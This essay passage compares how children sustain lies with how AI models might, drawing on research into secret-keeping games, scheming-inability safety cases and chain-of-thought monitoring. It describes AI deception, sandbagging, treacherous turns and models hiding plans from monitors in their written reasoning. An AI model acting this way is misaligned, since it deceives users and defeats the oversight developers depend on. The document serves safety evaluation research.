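The claim that a system must meet the demands "somehow" is therefore hard to dispute, but it is little help in deciding what to look for. The Alignment Forum post distinguishes descriptions of what a system believes and wants from descriptions of the algorithm it runs. Its example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. We can say the program "knows" that one move is better than another, but no single part of the program has to contain that fact. A model might likewise keep a story consistent without a component that resembles working memory. So if it fails a test adapted from child psychology, such as a Stroop test, that is only weak evidence that it can't sustain a lie.

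The demands of lying also depend on the listener. If a buyer asks no questions, the salesman only has to tell the first lie. So an AI system that has deceived a trusting user for weeks may have met very few of these demands, and someone who asked harder questions might expose it in minutes.

A system that fails also doesn't always contradict itself. Baldelli and colleagues found that some models revealed the secret word outright, which ends the deception without a contradiction. Others confirmed several words, confirmed a different word from the one they later revealed, or denied every word. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied everything, while the larger GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed plausible words in hangman. Any one of these confirmations or denials would have looked fine by itself, so the researchers could detect these failures only by asking about several words in separate copies of the same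 conversation.

### How an AI's situation differs from a child's

A researcher can copy a conversation with a model and ask fifty different questions from the same point. She can't do this with a four-year-old, because once she has asked what the toy is, she can't go back and ask something else instead. The copies can't exchange information, so details the model makes up on the spot may differ between them, whereas details in its notes or weights should match. A model may therefore have to withstand much harder questioning than a child does.

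To judge whether "elephant" is a suspicious guess, a psychologist has to estimate how often other children who haven't seen the secret would guess it. An AI researcher can instead ask the same model the question without showing it the secret, as many times as she likes.

A model usually has access to the whole conversation and doesn't need to answer within a second or two. A child may abandon a lie because she is frightened or ashamed, and her face may give her away. A model in a text conversation has no face to control, and it isn't clear whether anything in it functions like fear or shame.

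Many models can also accidentally reveal the truth in their written reasoning, which their developers can read. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) distinguishes three levels of ability to plan a deception. At the lowest level, a model can plan only in writing where a monitor would easily recognise the plan. At the middle level, it can disguise the plan in its writing, and at the highest, it can plan without writing anything down. The middle level is probably the closest a model comes to a child's problem of not blurting out "a red dog".

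Models seem to have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes research in which they largely failed to follow instructions about what to write there, although they readily followed such instructions in their final answers. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute has found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content but struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Models may need this control less as they become able to solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. The same report describes GPT-6 Astra solving, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the best earlier model, the equivalent figure was about six minutes.

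### From a missing capacity to safety

If a model lacks something that deception requires, it might seem safe to conclude that it won't deceive anyone. AI researchers have made arguments of this form about scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that the developers don't share. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* calls the approach "scheming inability". In 2025, Google DeepMind published such an argument about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined as outside reviewers. It runs as follows:

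- To cause severe harm, a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in).
- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- So it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the developer only has to show that one ability is missing. But the argument fails if severe harm is possible without that ability. Barrett and colleagues give two examples in which people caused such harm without stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

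These examples count against the claim that severe harm requires stealth. An AI that can't keep up a lie for five minutes might still cause severe harm with one bad change that nobody checks. Since nobody in the examples was deceiving anyone, they leave open whether sustained deception requires stealth.

It is also hard to show that a model lacks an ability. Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on those tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities needed in real use. They compare how likely the results would be if the model lacked the ability with how likely they would be if it had it. Suppose a model without the ability fails a test 95 percent of the time and a model with it fails 20 percent of the time. If both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a failure raises the probability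 that the ability is missing from 50 to 83 percent. If a capable model would fail 60 percent of the time, the probability rises to only 61 percent. A capable model might fail that often because the test withholds tools it normally has, or because it underperforms on purpose (known as sandbagging). A poor score may therefore reflect unwillingness, as with children who could lie but don't.

### Whether weak liars would give a warning

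Some people expect AI systems to be bad at deception before they are good at it, which would give developers time to react. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 against the idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI acts friendly while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to resist its operators. He argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, and related this to the everyday observation that "maintaining a web of lies rapidly gets very complicated". People sometimes call his alternative, in which the AI gives itself away first, a "sordid stumble".

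Children fit Goertzel's picture quite well. They start lying years before they can keep a lie going, and an adult who asks one more question usually catches them. But toddlers lie badly partly because they don't foresee that question. An AI able to estimate its chances might not try to deceive anyone until it was likely to succeed. An AI could also learn to mislead people without ever telling a clumsy lie, if its training rewarded whatever answers they liked and some of those answers were false. And clumsy lies serve as a warning only if someone asks the follow-up question.

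Wheaton argues in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later, requires four properties. Two of them, long-term goals and situational awareness, are in Wheaton's view very unlikely to appear in pre-training, the first stage of training. Whether deceptive alignment emerges afterwards depends on the order in which the properties develop, and Wheaton considers the dangerous orders unlikely. The argument is mainly about why a model would deceive and doesn't settle how well it could. An agent with no long-term goals might still keep up a lie until the end of a task.

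The opposing argument is that sustained deception needs only general abilities, which useful agents already have. An agent that spends a day rewriting a large program must remember what it has changed, plan ahead and work out what its user knows. It could use the same abilities to keep up a lie. According to the Alignment Forum post, language models are likely to have the capacities behind strategic deception already, at least to some degree. Barrett and colleagues raise the related concern that DeepMind's argument relies on models lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are trying to build because they make products more useful.

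An AI also needn't gain these abilities together. In children, language, memory, self-control and theory of mind all improve over the same few years, so weakness in one suggests that the others are immature too. AI progress can be jagged, as CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* puts it, and models that remember lists better than people do can still fail a Stroop test. A missing ability may also be quicker to supply in an AI than in a child, whose working memory takes years to develop. Baldelli and colleagues made their models mostly consistent at hangman by adding private notes that the software updated every turn, without changing the models' weights.

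For agents that already complete long tasks, the argument from general abilities seems stronger, at least for memory, planning and understanding the user. It is weaker for keeping a secret out of thousands of words of visible reasoning, because ordinary work rarely requires it. Models still have difficulty doing this, which is some evidence that they couldn't yet hide a complicated deception from a monitor that reads everything they write. That evidence may not last, because *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. Barrett and colleagues recommend that any safety argument based on inability state what behaviour would show that it no longer holds.

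### Testing the capacities separately

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of AI behaviour they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Testing the capacities one at a time partly avoids this problem, because many of the tests can use honest tasks. For example, a model that loses track of a true story will probably lose track of a false one. The results in the table's last column would suggest a missing capacity only if the model had a reason to do well and the same memory and tools as in normal use.

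| Capacity | Function in a lie | Evidence from children | Counterpart in an AI system | Result that would suggest its absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing the truth | Makes the statement a lie and not a mistake | Fairly good from about three; poor at two, when "yes" and "no" are unreliable | A stable answer to neutral questions | The neutral answer is wrong or keeps changing |
| Inhibitory control | Keeps the truth from slipping out | Mixed: several positive studies, mostly small, and some that found no link | Keeping a secret out of both answers and written reasoning | The model mentions the secret as often as a copy that is free to mention it |
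| Working memory | Holds the truth and earlier answers in mind | Weak: small studies of lies that last minutes | The context window, and the ability to use the right part of it | In a long honest conversation, the model can't tell its latest answer from earlier ones |
| Long-term memory | Keeps the story the same over days | Almost none on lies that children choose to tell | Records that carry over between conversations | The story changes although the software saved it |
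| Private state | Stores a secret that the speaker made up | None needed: children have it | Private notes or retained reasoning | Copies of one conversation confirm different secrets, as in the test by Baldelli and colleagues |
| First-order belief | Shows what the listener doesn't know | Moderate: a small but reliable link, and a training experiment | Working out what the user has and hasn't seen | The model expects the same belief whether or not the user saw the evidence |
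| Second-order belief | Shows what the listener thinks the speaker could know | Mixed: several studies link it to lie maintenance, but its overall link with lying is weaker than that of first-order belief | Answering as a speaker without the secret would | The model's guesses differ clearly from those of an innocent copy |
| Planning | Prepares for follow-up questions | Weak: few studies, and tests that also measure self-control | Reasoning before the first answer | Advance notice of the questions doesn't improve an inconsistent story |
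| Cognitive flexibility | Adapts one false claim to different questions | Very little direct evidence | Restating one claim in whatever form a question requires | The model claims to have a bird, then says "yes" when asked if it has a fish instead |
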